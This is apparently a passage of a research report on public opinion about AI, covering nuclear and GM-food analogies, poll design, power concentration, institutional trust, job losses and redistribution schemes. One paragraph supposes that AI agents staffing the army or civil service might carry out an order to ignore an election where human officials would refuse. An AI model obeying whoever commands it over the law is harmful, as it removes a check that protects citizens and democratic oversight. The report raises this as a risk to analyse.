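| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Americans in favour of building more reactors: 69% in 1977, 46% just after the accident (CBS News) | Stricter safety rules in the United States, but no ban |
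| Chernobyl, 1986 | The same American question: 34% in favour (CBS News) | Italy gave up nuclear power after a referendum, while France kept its reactors |
| Fukushima, 2011: the United States | In favour of nuclear energy: 57% days before the accident, 57% a year later (Gallup) | Regulators approved new reactors in 2012 |
| Fukushima, 2011: Japan | Restarting reactors first won majority support in 2023, at 51% (*Asahi Shimbun*) | Nearly all reactors stood idle for years, and restarts began in 2015 |
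| GM food in Europe | Wanted it encouraged: 27% in 2005, 23% in 2010 (Eurobarometer) | No new crop approvals from 1998 to 2004, then compulsory labels |

A single accident can clearly move public opinion a long way, but how long the effect lasts depends on where people live. Shortly after Fukushima, CBS News found 43 per cent of Americans in favour of new reactors, down from 57 per cent in 2008. Gallup asked a different question, but its results suggest that any effect had gone within a year. In Japan, where the accident forced well over 100,000 people from their homes, the effect lasted more than a decade. The American figures after Chernobyl are harder to interpret because they come seven years after the previous ones in the table, and rising costs and years of protest could have caused much of the fall. The two Reuters/Ipsos polls on AI have a similar problem, since fourteen months of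 other news separate them.

Policy followed opinion only loosely. Germany responded to Fukushima more drastically than Japan did, closing eight reactors almost immediately and setting a date for the rest. It had a strong Green party, a protest movement dating from the 1970s and an earlier phase-out plan that the government had recently weakened. Birkland's theory predicts a stronger response under these conditions. A policy can also outlast the opinion that helped to produce it. By the time the last German reactors closed in April 2023, polls showed a majority against closing them.

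Opinion can turn against a technology without any accident, as it did with GM food in Europe. No one is known to have fallen ill because an approved food was genetically modified. But the first American GM soya reached Europe in 1996, the year the British government admitted, after years of reassurance, that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people. Europeans had just learnt to distrust officials who called food safe, and the new crops offered shoppers no obvious benefit. Supermarkets could also respond without waiting for a law, and several British chains removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products. Opposition lasted well over a decade, much longer than Americans' reaction to Fukushima.

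AI resembles GM food in that people distrust the companies and many feel that nobody asked them. But most Americans now use AI, and half told ABC News that it was good for them personally, whereas few shoppers felt they would miss GM soya. AI is also harder to reject for a country or company that fears its rivals. A power company could burn gas instead of building reactors, and a baker could use ordinary flour instead of GM soya, without worrying that it would soon fall behind competitors.

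The public also learns less from AI accidents than from nuclear ones. Nobody could hide a meltdown for long once radiation had crossed a border, but people learn of many AI incidents only if a company notices and discloses them. Reactors of one design run for decades, so an accident at one is a reason to worry about the others. An AI company can replace a faulty model within months and say the problem is solved, whether or not it is. The worst accident people fear from AI would kill everyone, so support for preventing it has to come from warnings or smaller accidents.

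### How to measure the effect of the next accident

A good study would have to start before the accident. Since nobody knows when one will happen, researchers would need to ask the same questions every month or so, ideally of the same people. Asking people afterwards what they used to think works poorly because they tend to remember their old views as closer to their new ones than they were. The questions should cover which side people take, how strongly they hold their views, how AI ranks against other issues and whether they have heard of the incident. Researchers should also offer a real petition and check who signs it, then repeat everything months later to see which changes last.

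Many polls are too small to detect a modest change. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of size *d* between two separate random samples, each needs roughly this many people:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here *p* is the share who hold the view, 1.96 sets the usual standard of statistical significance and 0.84 corresponds to the 80 per cent chance. For a view held by 62 per cent, detecting a shift of three percentage points takes about 4,100 people per poll. Interviewing the same people in both polls takes fewer, because stable differences between them cancel out. If their answers in the two polls had a correlation of 0.6, about 1,640 people would be enough.

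Even then, other news might explain the change. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people who happened to answer a survey just before an event with those who answered just after it, since only a few days of other news separate them. Rutgers may already have the data to try this, because its 2026 survey ran from 5 July to 1 August and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Early and late respondents may differ, so researchers would have to check that the two groups were alike in age, party and use of AI. The comparison would also miss any reaction in August, when people learnt how many agents had taken part.

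## Does concentrated wealth and power turn people against AI?

An AI system that never had an accident could still leave its owners with far more power than anyone else. Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies, and many also worry about governments using AI to control people. But it is unclear whether these worries make anyone oppose AI, because researchers have rarely tested whether support changes depending on who owns the AI.

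### What could become concentrated, and in whose hands

Power concentration is a shift of economic, political or military power to a few firms, people or states. AI could cause it in at least four ways:

- Computing power could stay with the few companies that own the largest data centres or make the chips inside them. Anyone can download an openly published model, but serving it to millions of people still takes a lot of this hardware.
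- Capital income, such as profits and dividends, could grow while wages shrink, which would benefit shareholders. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, cites economists at the International Monetary Fund who found that the highest-income workers in Britain already depend least on wages and own the most wealth.
- Control of the strongest models could stay with a handful of developers, who decide what their models will and won't do. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, warn that a government which buys such a model hands some of its authority to the developer.
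- Surveillance and force could become cheaper for whoever runs the state, if AI can read everyone's messages and drones can replace soldiers.

Fixing one of these problems can leave the others unchanged or make them worse. Breaking up the largest AI company would spread control of the models, but it wouldn't move any income from shareholders to employees. Nationalising it would transfer power from its owners to a government that may already have a lot.

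### The bargaining-power argument

Governments and owners have long needed ordinary people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Because people could strike, evade taxes or refuse to fight, those in power had a reason to give them a say. If AI can do the work and the fighting, and its owners pay most of the tax, that reason weakens. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that citizens would lose leverage in several areas of life at once, no matter how well developers had aligned their models.

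The argument adapts a theory of democratisation from *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, a 2006 book by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They start from a rich elite that rules a poorer majority. In a crisis, such as a lost war or a slump, the majority may be able to threaten revolution. The elite can promise concessions, but everyone knows it may withdraw them once the crisis has passed. Giving people the vote makes the promise believable, because the majority can then set taxes itself for years to come. Earl Grey, the British prime minister, told Parliament in 1831 that he wanted to extend the vote to prevent revolution.

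The elite can also use force to resist democracy, and it will if repression costs less than democracy. Suppose the elite earns 100 and a democratic majority would tax away 30 of it (these numbers are invented). If repression would cost 40, because strikes would close the factories and some soldiers would refuse to fire, the elite keeps more by sharing power (70) than by using force (60). If AI runs the factories and flies the drones, repression might cost only 10. The elite would then keep 90 by using force, compared with 70 by sharing power.

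Jobs matter less in this theory than one might expect, because the majority protects itself by being able to threaten the elite, and people without jobs can still riot. AI in the police and the army would therefore weaken citizens more directly than AI in offices. Mass unemployment could even make revolt more likely, although upheaval doesn't always help democracy. Dorrell points out that German unemployment was just over 30 per cent in 1933, the year Hitler took power.

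If AI made the elite much richer, they would lose more to taxes under democracy, but the majority would also have more to gain from a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson expected democratisation to be most likely at middling levels of inequality.

Job losses could still change whom a government listens to, because taxes on workers pay for much of what it does. Dorrell reports that taxes on employment supplied just over 67 per cent of US government revenue in 2024 and 46 per cent of Britain's. If that revenue disappeared and a few AI companies paid for most public spending, ministers would have a strong reason to keep those companies happy, much as a government that depends on oil revenue has a strong reason to protect its oil industry.

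### Pensioners, Norwegians and dockworkers

People can have political power without being useful to the economy. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, yet politicians in most rich democracies are afraid to cut pensions because pensioners vote. Courts protect people who have never had a job, and parties, churches and charities can organise them.

But somebody has to enforce a vote or a court judgment. A president who ignored an election result today would need thousands of officials and soldiers to cooperate, and many might refuse, whereas AI agents in their jobs might comply. So the pensioners' example is reassuring only as long as people staff the army and the civil service, or AI systems in those jobs obey the law rather than whoever gives the orders.

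Norway is a better counterexample to the worry about taxes. Its government earns a great deal from oil and gas, saves much of the money in a public fund and remains one of the most democratic in the world. However, Norway had been a democracy for decades before it found oil in 1969, and most working-age Norwegians still have jobs and pay taxes. An established democracy can evidently survive a windfall, but we can't tell from Norway whether one can survive when it no longer needs its citizens' work.

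The evidence from other oil producers is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no general sign that oil had made them less democratic. Some oil-rich autocracies were already autocratic before they discovered oil.

Workers can also use their bargaining power while they still have it. Dorrell reports that Hollywood screenwriters won limits on AI in scriptwriting after striking in 2023. Striking dockworkers later won protection against fully automated equipment, but not the total ban on automation they wanted. Both groups succeeded because their employers still needed them, which supports the argument about bargaining power. But by Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning, a right won during a crisis can outlast the leverage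 that won it, which is a reason to seek legal protections early.

Companies can also gain power over a government while elections continue. In regulatory capture, a regulator comes to serve the industry it should control. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a preprint on the American Political Science Association's server, argues that AI makes capture more attractive. AI's need for computing power has concentrated capital and increased investment in fixed assets, giving the technology sector a stronger interest in influencing its regulators.

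AI companies plausibly have an interest in capturing regulators, because a company that has spent billions on a data centre can't move it when the rules change. But this also gives governments leverage, since a building is much easier to tax than software, and having an interest in capturing a regulator is very different from succeeding. The preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, describes a majority as seemingly optimistic about AI's overall impact. That fits poorly with the American polls of autumn 2026, although the preprint adds that answers vary with how the question is framed.

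### How much concentration worries people

Americans worry about concentrated power, but they worry more about AI being used to deceive and repress people. Travis M.'s *Study Report* describes a survey of 403 American adults by Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, in October 2025. Participants rated 16 concerns about AI, one at a time and in random order, from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). Misinformation ranked first and scams second. The table shows how the concerns most closely related to power and wealth ranked.

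| Rank | Concern | What participants read, in short |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Authoritarian control | Regimes or other powerful entities use AI for mass surveillance, manipulation and suppression |
| 4 | Job losses | AI replaces human labour on a large scale |
| 5 | Concentration of power | A few people, companies or governments monopolise advanced AI and gain control over society |
| 7 | Ceding control to AI | AI takes over more decisions and people have less say |
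| 11 | Inequality | The gains from AI go mostly to the wealthy or influential |
| 13 | Superintelligence | AI far surpasses humans and can shape civilisation |

The gap between authoritarian control and concentration of power is probably real, because their margins of error did not overlap. Further down the list, many neighbouring concerns were too close to tell apart, so the exact rank of fifth means little.

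The wording may explain part of the gap. The definition of authoritarian control listed harms that are easy to picture, such as surveillance, while the definition of concentrated power described a situation and left participants to work out what a monopolist might do to them. A random half of the participants also read longer descriptions with examples, such as a company that commands a workforce of a billion. These raised average concern by 0.14 points, too little to distinguish from chance. But that average covers all 16 concerns, so the effect on one of them could be larger.

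People who had one concern about AI tended to have the others too. The average correlation between any two concerns was 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in answers. This makes ordinary surveys a poor way to find out whether concentrated wealth and power turn people against AI. Opponents of AI who said they feared concentrated power would probably say they feared scams and deepfakes too, and any of these fears, or none of them, could be the cause of their opposition.

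Power may be a less partisan subject than inequality. In the Clearer Thinking study, conservatives worried somewhat less about inequality (a correlation of −0.22, or about 5 per cent of the variation), but their concern about concentrated power was not noticeably different. Politicians at both ends of the spectrum have found common ground on power. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders headlined a forum with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and complained there that a handful of the world's richest people had made virtually all the decisions about AI, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

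Experts may rank concentration of power higher than the public does. In 2024, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues asked European policymakers, academics and campaigners about AI's risks to democratic societies for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). Concentration of power came first, at 55 per cent, and disinformation second, at 46 per cent. But only about 22 people answered, so the gap between the two risks is about two people.

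A larger American poll asked directly about democracy. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* reports that about three in five likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio considered AI a threat to American democracy, and a larger share worried about the industry's campaign spending. One of the poll's two sponsors campaigns for strict regulation of AI, and respondents who called AI a threat to democracy could have been thinking of either deepfakes or monopolies.

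### Firms, governments or foreign rivals?

Distrust is most obvious towards AI companies. In a Quinnipiac poll from around the start of October 2026, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to El Balad's Arabic news report *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

Many young adults distrust particular technology executives. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on a CNBC poll that asked over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best, with 35 per cent trusting him. Sixty-nine per cent did not trust Sam Altman, 70 per cent Elon Musk and 71 per cent Mark Zuckerberg. Distrust was highest for Alex Karp (81 per cent) and Peter Thiel (79 per cent). Karp runs Palantir, which sells data-analysis software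 to armed forces and police, and Thiel co-founded it. Their results may reflect a fear of surveillance, but both men are also outspoken about politics. Some respondents had presumably never heard of them and may have answered "don't trust" for that reason.

The table sets these results beside others on governments and rivals.

| Poll | Asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, from El Balad | Leaders of AI companies | 74% have little or no trust in them |
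| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026, from The Straits Times | AI companies | 73% worry that they have not done enough to prevent serious harm |
| AP-NORC, September 2026, from the Los Angeles Times | President Trump | 67% disapprove of his performance on AI |
| RAND, spring 2025, from Sargent and colleagues | China as the world leader in AI | 72% rate their concern at 6 or more out of 10 |

The percentages don't show whom people fear most, because each poll asked a different question. Disapproval of Trump, for instance, doesn't necessarily mean fear of state power. A science teacher in Utah complained to AP that he lets the companies do whatever they want. She seems to want a stronger government, at least on AI.

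It would be fairer to compare institutions by asking the same question about each, as GovAI did in its 2018 survey. People rated their confidence in five institutions chosen at random from a list that included the military, the intelligence agencies and companies such as Google and Facebook, according to the questionnaire in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019) reports that university researchers and the US military ranked highest, with 50 and 49 per cent respectively expressing at least a fair amount of confidence in them. The questionnaire is dated, since it gave OpenAI as its example of a non-profit research organisation.

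In a more recent RAND survey, Sargent and colleagues asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The options included private firms, the US government, a foreign government, a public-private partnership and a multinational partnership. People could also say that no oversight was necessary. The most popular answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose a kind of oversight, more than half picked one of the two partnerships.

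Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion. It could equally express a strong opinion, since people who trusted none of these institutions had no other way to say so. Ruth, the bookkeeper, might well have chosen it because she distrusts both the companies and Washington. A separate "not sure" option would have distinguished people with no opinion from people who trusted none of the institutions.

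Fear of China may make people more willing to accept concentrated power at home. In RAND's statistical model, each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership multiplied the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" by e^0.135, or about 1.14. For someone nine points more concerned, the odds would be about 3.4 times as high:

e^(9 × 0.135) ≈ 3.4

The equivalent figure for private firms is about 2.6. Concern about China had no clear relationship with support for a multinational partnership. These are correlations, so a third trait, such as patriotism, could explain both the fear and the choice. But they suggest that a politician could use the threat of a foreign monopoly to defend a domestic one.

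Most respondents still choose safety over international competition when pollsters ask them to weigh the two. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69 per cent thought it important to keep competing with China, but 81 per cent said safety should take priority over staying ahead. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent favoured safe and responsible development, while 23 per cent favoured staying ahead of the rest of the world.

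People in China also seem to prefer their own country's AI. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) found that users there trusted the Chinese model DeepSeek more than ChatGPT, and that the difference was larger for emotional trust than for judgements of competence. The products' country of origin may not be the whole reason, because they also differ in how well they work in Chinese and how easily people in China can use them.

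### Would a different owner change people's minds?

The closest experiments vary who regulates AI, where it comes from or how a government uses it, rather than who owns it.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people chose between policy packages with randomly varied features. They preferred government authority over private authority and international rules over national ones. The preference for government was clear for AI in policing but disappeared for AI in the workplace, so people don't seem to want the state in charge of everything. Support for regulating AI was significantly linked to seeing AI as a high risk, but not to trust in technology firms. This suggests that distrust of the companies isn't the main reason people want rules, since one would then expect those who trusted them least to want rules most.

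In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), people discussed a political or non-political topic with a chatbot they believed was American or Chinese. The chatbot's apparent nationality didn't affect how persuasive it was. People may therefore tell pollsters that they dread Chinese leadership in AI and still find a Chinese chatbot as persuasive as an American one. The result is weak evidence about whether they would accept China controlling the world's strongest model.

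Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how government use of AI affects people's trust and sense of control. People in Britain read descriptions of tax administration, welfare benefits or bail decisions, with either human officials or AI doing the work. When the text stressed the AI's efficiency, trust in government rose, but people felt they had less control. Both trust and the sense of control fell sharply when other versions pointed out that officials couldn't understand the AI's decisions, that the government couldn't easily go back to managing without it, or that citizens had no way to challenge it.

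The government was in charge in every version of the experiment, so the results can't show whether people would mind a private owner more. Participants also disliked a system after reading about its faults, which is unsurprising. But the experiment raises the possibility that people care less about who holds power than about whether anyone can take it back.

Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports on a survey in which 69 per cent supported forcing big AI companies to give half their stock to a public wealth fund. Stock normally brings both votes and dividends, so we can't tell from a single question whether people wanted the control or the money. We also can't tell whether they would welcome more powerful AI once they had a share in it.

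A better experiment would describe a powerful AI system with the same abilities, benefits and dangers to everyone, but randomly vary who owns it. The description could name no owner, an American company, the US government, a Chinese company, a partnership of several countries, or a public fund in which every adult has an equal share. The researchers would also randomise whether the profits went to the owner or to everyone, and whether a court could order a shutdown. They would then ask participants whether companies should be allowed to build the system, offer them a real petition to sign for or against it, and ask again some months later.

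The study would need about 9,400 people, or about 1,570 for each of six versions, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point difference in support between two owners, assuming half of people support the system. The same sample could also test the effects of sharing profits and of giving a court the power to shut the system down, because the researchers would randomise all three features independently. Testing whether sharing profits matters more under one owner than another would take about four times as many people, because it compares two differences, each with its own error.

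The version with no named owner is essential as a baseline. If support were lower when the text named an American company than when it named no owner, ownership would be part of why people oppose AI. If support stayed the same under every owner but rose when everyone received the profits, people would seem to mind concentrated wealth more than concentrated control. If support barely differed between versions, breaking up or nationalising AI companies would be unlikely to make AI more popular.

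## How do job losses and the sharing of gains affect trust and support?

When people expect AI to destroy jobs, they seem to trust democracy less, and some want more protection from the government. It is much less clear whether sharing the gains would make them more favourable to AI, because researchers have often asked people which sharing schemes they like but have rarely tested whether a scheme changes anyone's view of AI. This is a serious gap because about seven in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

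### Trust in democracy

*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) begins with survey answers from 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI replaces jobs rather than creating them were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after the researchers controlled for politics, background and attitudes to technology. On average, respondents leaned only slightly towards replacement, scoring 3.16 on a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*. The survey dates from 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, so it is a poor guide to how many Europeans now believe AI replaces jobs.

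People who are dissatisfied with democracy may also be pessimistic about AI, so Granulo and colleagues ran experiments to test whether expecting AI to replace jobs itself lowers trust. They recruited 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Some participants read about a future in which AI replaces jobs, and others read about one in which it creates jobs. In both countries, those who read about replacement reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future developments in AI. An earlier version of the paper reported the same pattern among 400 Americans, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

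ScienceBlog describes the effect in Britain as "very large" but gives no figure. By a common rule of thumb, that label means a gap of more than one standard deviation, which would be an extraordinary change in people's trust in their institutions after reading a short text. More likely, participants were partly judging the future they had just imagined. Someone who pictures millions out of work may well say that trust in democracy would suffer, even if their own trust in Parliament hasn't fallen.

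The experiments compared two opposite texts, so they can't show which one changed people's views. Suppose trust averaged 40 out of 100 after the text about lost jobs and 60 after the text about new ones. If trust was 60 beforehand, the text about lost jobs caused the whole difference, but if it was 40, the text about new jobs did. The second possibility is realistic, at least in the United States, because most Americans already expect job losses and would learn little from reading about them. A third group that read a neutral text would help to distinguish these possibilities.

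The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* suggests that better communication could restore trust, by telling people that democratic choices can shape AI's effect on work. Its experiments tested a different message, that AI will create jobs. If that prediction turned out to be false, a government that had spread it would probably lose more trust than it had gained. The message about democratic choices is more honest, but people may believe it only if they can see their government making such choices.

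### Why do some warnings change policy views and others not?

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people want more from the government when they think AI will soon disrupt jobs. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises their March 2024 experiment on 2,440 American adults. Three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected transformative AI to replace workers in a wide range of jobs, from software engineering to nursing, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A control group read no forecast. Taken together, the forecasts made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment but did not change support for a basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

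Bringing the date closer did not generally increase worry about losing jobs either. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry, perhaps because people found that forecast more believable than the others.

The result does not rule out modest changes in policy views. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that split opinion evenly, the experiment would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about eight percentage points between two groups, or about six and a half between the control group and the other three combined. If a forecast had raised support for a basic income by three points, the experiment would probably not have detected the change.

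An earlier experiment did find political effects. Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, surveyed 4,284 Americans who were working or looking for work. On average, they put the chance of losing their job to automation, robots or AI within ten years at 35 per cent. Golin and Rauh then told some of them the average risk reported by workers in the same narrow occupation in a 2020 survey. For example, a bookkeeper who had guessed 30 per cent might learn that the average among other bookkeepers was 50 per cent.

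The higher this figure was compared with a person's own guess, the higher the income tax and the basic income they wanted. People whose figure was 50 to 100 points above their guess raised their preferred average tax rate by four percentage points, and the basic income they wanted more than doubled (a rise of 77 log points). Such large gaps were probably rare, though, since even workers in transport and food service, where fear was especially high, put their own risk at just under half on average.

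There are several plausible reasons why the two experiments gave different results:

- Golin and Rauh told people about their own occupation, while Menon and Zhang told them about workers in general. Someone who reads that AI will replace many workers can assume that it will replace somebody else. In a similar experiment by Ladreit, which Golin and Rauh discuss, information about the whole economy did not change how people saw the risk to their own occupation, and their policy views stayed the same.
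- Golin and Rauh compared the new figure with what each person had believed before. Menon and Zhang's forecasts could be alarming to one reader and reassuring to another. A man who already expected to lose his job by 2028 might relax on reading 2060, and such reactions would partly cancel out in the average.
- The policy questions differed. A person can easily raise the tax rate she wants from 20 to 24 per cent, but a change of that size may not be enough to turn her from an opponent of basic income into a supporter.
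- Golin and Rauh surveyed only people in the labour force, whereas a general sample of adults includes pensioners, who have no job to lose.

The first reason seems the most important, because it also explains Ladreit's result. A single experiment could test it by giving one random group a forecast for their own occupation and another group the same forecast for the whole economy. Until someone does this, it is risky to conclude that job losses won't trouble the public, because real losses would arrive one occupation at a time and the people in that occupation would hear about them.

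Both experiments suggest that fear can discourage some kinds of political participation. Golin and Rauh found that bad news made people less likely to want to vote in the next presidential election, which fits Granulo and colleagues' finding that people withdraw from politics. But the bad news also made them more likely to say they would join a union and to place themselves on the left. Perhaps workers who fear for their jobs lose faith in national elections sooner than in local action such as joining a union.

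### Whom people expect to win and lose

People's wishes also depend on how they think AI's gains will spread through the economy. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) look beyond jobs, since a person who loses wages because of AI might still gain from cheaper or better products. They surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians in November 2023. Participants watched a short video about ChatGPT, then answered eight questions about how adopting such a tool would affect a company's profits, the demand for its products, their quality and price, the number of workers, their skills and wages, and inequality among them.

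The researchers sorted the answers with latent class analysis, a method for finding hidden groups of people who tend to answer a set of questions alike. They didn't have to define the groups beforehand, but they did have to choose how many there would be. They chose four because adding more groups improved the fit less and less.

| Group | Share | What they expect |
|---|---|---|
| Substituters | 37.5% | Companies profit, while workers lose skills, wages and jobs, and customers pay more for worse products |
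| Complementers | 33.5% | Workers become better at their jobs and products improve, but prices rise and companies hire less |
| Uncertains | 17% | They don't know |
| Skeptics | 12% | AI makes little difference to anything |

Even the optimists didn't expect the gains to reach everyone. Complementers thought that products would improve but cost more, and that companies would hire fewer people. Few people expected lower prices, even though standard economics suggests that competition should push companies to pass at least some of the savings on to customers. They may doubt that AI companies will face much competition, or they may still have been angry about inflation when they answered in 2023.

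Participants could choose up to three of ten policies for managing the downsides of new technology. Regulating AI and retraining workers were popular in every group. Substituters were more likely than Complementers to choose regulation, cuts to immigration, and taxes on AI and automation, while Complementers were more likely to choose education and retraining. Cutting immigration doesn't stop companies from automating, but Borwein and colleagues suggest that people who expect jobs to become scarce see newcomers as more competition for those that remain.

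They conclude that politicians could easily exploit these beliefs, noting that American Substituters had been more likely to vote for Trump in 2020, while Canadian ones had been more likely to vote for the left-wing New Democratic Party in 2021. Both elections took place before ChatGPT existed, so views about it can't have influenced those votes. The difference between the two countries suggests that the belief isn't specific to the left or the right. American Democrats have since become more worried about AI than Republicans, but Trump's supporters may still include many people who think AI will take their jobs and who hear from him that it will make the country rich.

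Advertising the benefits of AI may also do little to change people's beliefs about who will win and lose. The researchers told some participants how AI could help different kinds of workers before asking for their predictions, and this made little difference to their answers.

### Retraining, cash or keeping the job

People who fear that AI will take their job are most drawn to policies that would let them keep it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, asked more than 27,000 people in 27 countries about this in its 2024 *Risks that Matter* survey. About 35 per cent of those who gave an answer thought an AI tool such as ChatGPT was likely to take over their job or job opportunities within five years. The share was almost the same among people with little schooling and graduates, whereas earlier waves of automation had mainly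 frightened people without degrees.

The table shows approximate support for four responses, after adjusting for age, sex, education, income and job security.

| Policy | Support among people who think AI is likely to take their job | Support among people who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on robots | 60% | 47% |
| Basic income | 55% | 50% |
| Retraining for adults | 53% | Over 60% |
| More unemployment benefit | About half | About half, but slightly lower |

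A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, with no duty to work or look for work. A robot tax is a tax on machines or software that replace workers. Companies pay payroll taxes on employees but nothing comparable on the software that replaces them, so a robot tax would remove one reason to automate. People who are frightened and people who are calm disagree most about this tax, the only one of the four policies that would make replacing a worker more expensive.

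Retraining has the opposite problem, because it appeals most to people who think they won't need it. One reason may be that it takes years to raise someone's income, while they have a mortgage to pay now. People may also doubt there will be a safe job to retrain for. A weaver whose mill closed could learn to repair the new looms, but Ruth, the bookkeeper, would have to guess which office work AI will still do badly in five years.

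Golin and Rauh's experiment complicates this explanation. Telling people that their occupation was at greater risk than they had thought raised their support for government-funded retraining, but did not make them more likely to say they would retrain. Perhaps they wanted the programme for others, or as a last resort. The ChatGPT users in Haslberger and colleagues' study also became keener on retraining without fearing more for their own jobs, so concern for other workers probably plays a part. The OECD figures come from a single survey and may partly reflect other differences between frightened and calm people, such as how useful they found their last training course.

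The choice between cash and work also reflects people's views of benefit claimants. In the OECD survey, people who thought many claimants don't deserve their benefits were more favourable to robot taxes and retraining, and less favourable to a basic income and unemployment benefit. People with lower incomes tended to prefer cash. A politician who wants broad support might therefore start with the robot tax, since it appeals to people sceptical of claimants and support for it isn't clearly related to income.

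Generous welfare states don't seem to make a robot tax less attractive to people who fear for their jobs, whose support for it is about equally high everywhere. Where governments already spend a lot on social protection, these people are less keen to expand unemployment benefit or introduce a basic income, presumably because they already have some of this protection. It is unclear whether a good safety net also makes people less afraid of AI. Only about 20 per cent of Austrians expected to lose their job to it, compared with more than half of Turks and South Koreans, but Estonians are as calm as Austrians, and Estonia spends less on social protection than most OECD countries.

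A public wealth fund would give citizens a share of companies' profits. In a separate survey, 69 per cent of Americans backed a fund financed with AI companies' stock. That figure can't show whether a fund is more popular than the other schemes, because it comes from one country and concerns a specific proposal that costs most people nothing. The OECD didn't ask about wealth funds. A fair comparison would ask the same people to rank a fund, a basic income, a robot tax, retraining and slower automation, and would state a drawback of each. For example, slower automation might mean slower growth, and a robot tax could make some products more expensive.

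Respondents would also need to know whether each policy would take effect before or after the job losses. A robot tax works by preventing some losses, while retraining, benefits and dividends mostly help people afterwards. A person who badly wants to keep her job may not accept that help as an alternative.

### What is a job worth besides the pay?

If people value their jobs for more than the money, replacing their income might not make up for losing them. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, investigated this with a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. (He works at Google DeepMind as well as at Oxford, and Google DeepMind supported the survey.)

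His theory is that a worker would need the following yearly payment to leave her job willingly:

T = M + (N_work − N_free) / α

Here M is her pay, N_work is everything else she gets from the job, such as purpose, company and status, and N_free is how much of those she would have without it. Dividing the difference between N_work and N_free by α, the value she places on an extra dollar, converts it into money. Suppose a nurse earns $50,000 a year and would give up $5,000 of it to keep the sense of purpose that she gets only at work. She would need $55,000 a year to leave. If she could find the same sense of purpose in her free time, she would need only $50,000.

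Jacobs classified people by what they valued most about work. A third put purpose, learning or contributing to society first, while 26 per cent put pay and benefits first, 23 per cent the company of others, and 17 per cent status. The proportions were similar among rich and poor and among office and manual workers, but varied by country. In the United States, 38 per cent put pay first, compared with 19 per cent in Denmark. The people sampled in India were mostly educated city-dwellers, so their answers show little about India as a whole.

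Jacobs concludes that a basic income may be necessary if AI displaces many workers, but that it might not make up for what they lose. This is plausible for the fifth of workers who said they would keep their job even if someone offered them 120 per cent of their pay to leave. For most people, though, the results suggest the opposite. The typical worker who put pay first would leave for 70 per cent of her current pay, and even the typical worker who put purpose first would leave for 80 per cent. The formula implies that both would gain more from their freedom than they would lose in purpose and companionship.

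Part of the reason may be that people could earn money elsewhere after leaving. Workers who cared most about status would leave for the smallest share of their pay, 60 per cent, and 55 per cent of them said they would move to other formal work, such as starting a business. That plan would be much less realistic if AI had taken over most paid work. Choosing to leave a job is also different from losing it. A teacher who would happily retire on 80 per cent of her salary might still feel humiliated if her school replaced her with software and paid her the same amount.

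The more immediate problem with a basic income is that the payment is small. A payment of $1,000 a month is $12,000 a year, which is 24 per cent of a $50,000 salary and about a third of what Jacobs' typical pay-oriented worker would need. People might therefore be angry at a government that paid this amount, even if none of them cared about the meaning of work.

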